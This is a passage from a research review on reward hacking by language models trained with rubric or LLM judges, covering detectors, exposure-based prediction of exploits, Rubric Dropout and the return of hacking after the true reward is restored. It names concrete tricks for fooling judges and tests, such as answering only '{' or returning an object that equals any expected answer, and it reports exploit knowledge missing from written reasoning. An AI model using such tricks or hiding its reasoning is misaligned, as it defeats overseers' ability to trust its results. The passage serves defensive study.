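Changing the bonus weight from 0.3 to 1.0 affected when hacking began but hardly affected how fast it spread. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses at every weight. It probably spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When asked for the layout directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

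The self-praise bias did the most damage. Training with it lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with either of the other two biases that the model exploited in medicine left the score slightly above 42.8.

### Detecting hacking from the training log

The detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that might explain the rising score, and searches for the step where that feature began to spread. With Qwen3.5-plus as the model, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the fixed layout, where the true starting point is unclear and could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Simpler monitors that read each step on its own missed the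 hacking in three of the six runs.

The detector should work much the same behind a gate, because it looks for changes in the responses. However, all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, which is probably easier to identify than several natural ones that spread together.

### Predicting the first exploit

It would be better to find the weakness before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which pattern a model will exploit first by calculating its exposure:

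$$256 \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here p̂ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and 256 is the number of responses per training step. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses but is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The model is therefore likely to exploit the first pattern sooner.

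Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The only reward came from a judge that compared the final answer with a reference. They studied 14 known ways to fool such judges, such as answering with only "{" or "Thought process:". Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fitted any of these patterns, so the researchers added the patterns to a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning.

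The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest frequency in two. In ten further runs, predictions based on exposure and recorded beforehand correctly identified the first exploit nine times.

The one miss shows what exposure leaves out. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary outputs, so the pattern offered little advantage. A refined score takes this into account:

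$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\mathrm{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where q₀ is the acceptance rate of the starting model's outputs. Both scores predict only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

These judges checked the answer itself, so the experiments resemble a faulty gate more than a faulty process score. A sound gate would reject a lone "{". For a process judge behind a sound gate, a developer could multiply the number of correct answers that contain a pattern by how much the judge overrates that pattern. This method seems untested, and it requires a list of patterns, which is harder to write for subtle matters of style than for empty answers.

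Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often one of the few rewarded responses in its group and so got a large advantage. With a correctness gate, the process score matters most on easy problems, so this pattern would probably reverse, with exploits of the process judge spreading first on easy problems.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric at every step to make the judge harder to exploit. It removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt share the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to prevent a trick aimed at one criterion from earning a reward every time.

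They trained Qwen3 models with a GPT-4o-mini judge, again without an outcome reward, and tested them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar divergence, but the two studies aren't fully independent because they share an author, a company (Scale AI) and a source of training rubrics.

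The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

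No dropout setting scored below its baseline, but the medical gains are small enough to be noise. Only one setting in the table was repeated, the 4-billion-parameter medical run with about 50% dropped, and the repeat scored 23.1%, which eliminates the gain. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The paper's mathematics may explain why. Before normalisation, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies a response's expected advantage by 1 − f, so dropout doesn't change which responses training favors on average. It only adds noise, mostly to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

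A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the largest gain comes from the medical setting, where the runs were repeated. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

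Stopping training early might work better than either method. Without dropout, the best checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, above the averages late in training with dropout. Choosing when to stop normally requires a trusted judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need one, which compares the probability of a response under the model with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In their four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the outside judges' score, so it is a useful but imprecise guide to when to stop.

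### Dropout with three rewards

Li and colleagues also tried Rubric Dropout in their test with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Both Qwen models exploited the two auxiliary rewards, and correctness fell well below the level reached with Trust-Anchored Gating.

This test doesn't fully settle whether dropout is useful. Rubrics in the medical training set have about 30 criteria on average, but this test used only three rewards. The original rule always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have dropped none of them, and Li and colleagues must have adapted it. The failure still makes sense, because dropout gives correctness no special protection. A developer could keep correctness as the gate and apply dropout only to the process rubric used to score accepted answers, but nobody seems to have tested this combination.

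### How much a stronger judge helps

The evidence for using a stronger judge is better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine (1.02 elsewhere in the paper) and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some decline remained because even a perfect judge can't apply criteria that the rubric doesn't contain.

Error rates measured before training can understate the benefit of a more accurate judge. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B before training, and about seven times as often during it. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because the first counts credit as undeserved if a majority of the outside judges disagreed, and the second only if all three rejected the criterion. The larger gap is still consistent with training pushing the model toward answers that the judge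 wrongly credits.

Lyu and colleagues found that a more accurate or larger judge can be easier to exploit. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in only one. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters accepted none of the 14 patterns more than 0.4% of the time, and no model exploited it. The much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems. Developers should test a judge on likely tricks as well as on ordinary responses.

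Cost is another obstacle, because Yang and colleagues' stronger judge is about 20 times as expensive per token as their training judge. A correctness gate reduces this cost somewhat, since the judge needs to score only the correct answers.

### Hacking after a return to the true reward

A developer might remove a process reward that has already taught a model bad behavior. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a similar correction in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with tests that had three deliberate loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

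Hacking reached 25% of responses around step 164. At about step 180, with the rate at 40%, the researchers switched to the complete tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

The model apparently still knew the loopholes. At each stage, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it might pass them without solving the task. Under the true reward, the share of programs for which the model clearly addressed all three points stayed at about 73%. This shows that the model could still explain the loopholes, but not that it was inclined to use them.

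The quick return of hacking is the stronger evidence, though part of the speed may come from the extra training. A model that had trained equally long on the complete tests and never learned to hack would have been a better comparison than the original model. The paper also doesn't state how many runs produced these figures.

About a third of the knowledge of exploits that the model showed when asked directly was missing from its written reasoning, even though the reward depended only on the tests. Rewarding the written reasoning could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders.

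The experiment suggests that removing a process reward late in training can suppress hacking without erasing what the model has learned. Restoring the same judge in a later training stage could then quickly bring the hacking back. The video-editing study by Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because it never restored the process reward after removing it.

Removing the process reward may also work less well for habits that don't affect correctness. In the programming experiment, the complete tests gave hacks almost no reward, so training discouraged them. An outcome reward doesn't discourage padding a correct solution with self-praise, because the padded solution earns the same reward as a plain one. Once the process reward is gone, training no longer encourages the padding, but it does little to remove it. In the video-editing study, the model kept viewing extra images after the process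 reward was removed. That habit was partly useful, but a useless one could persist in the same way.
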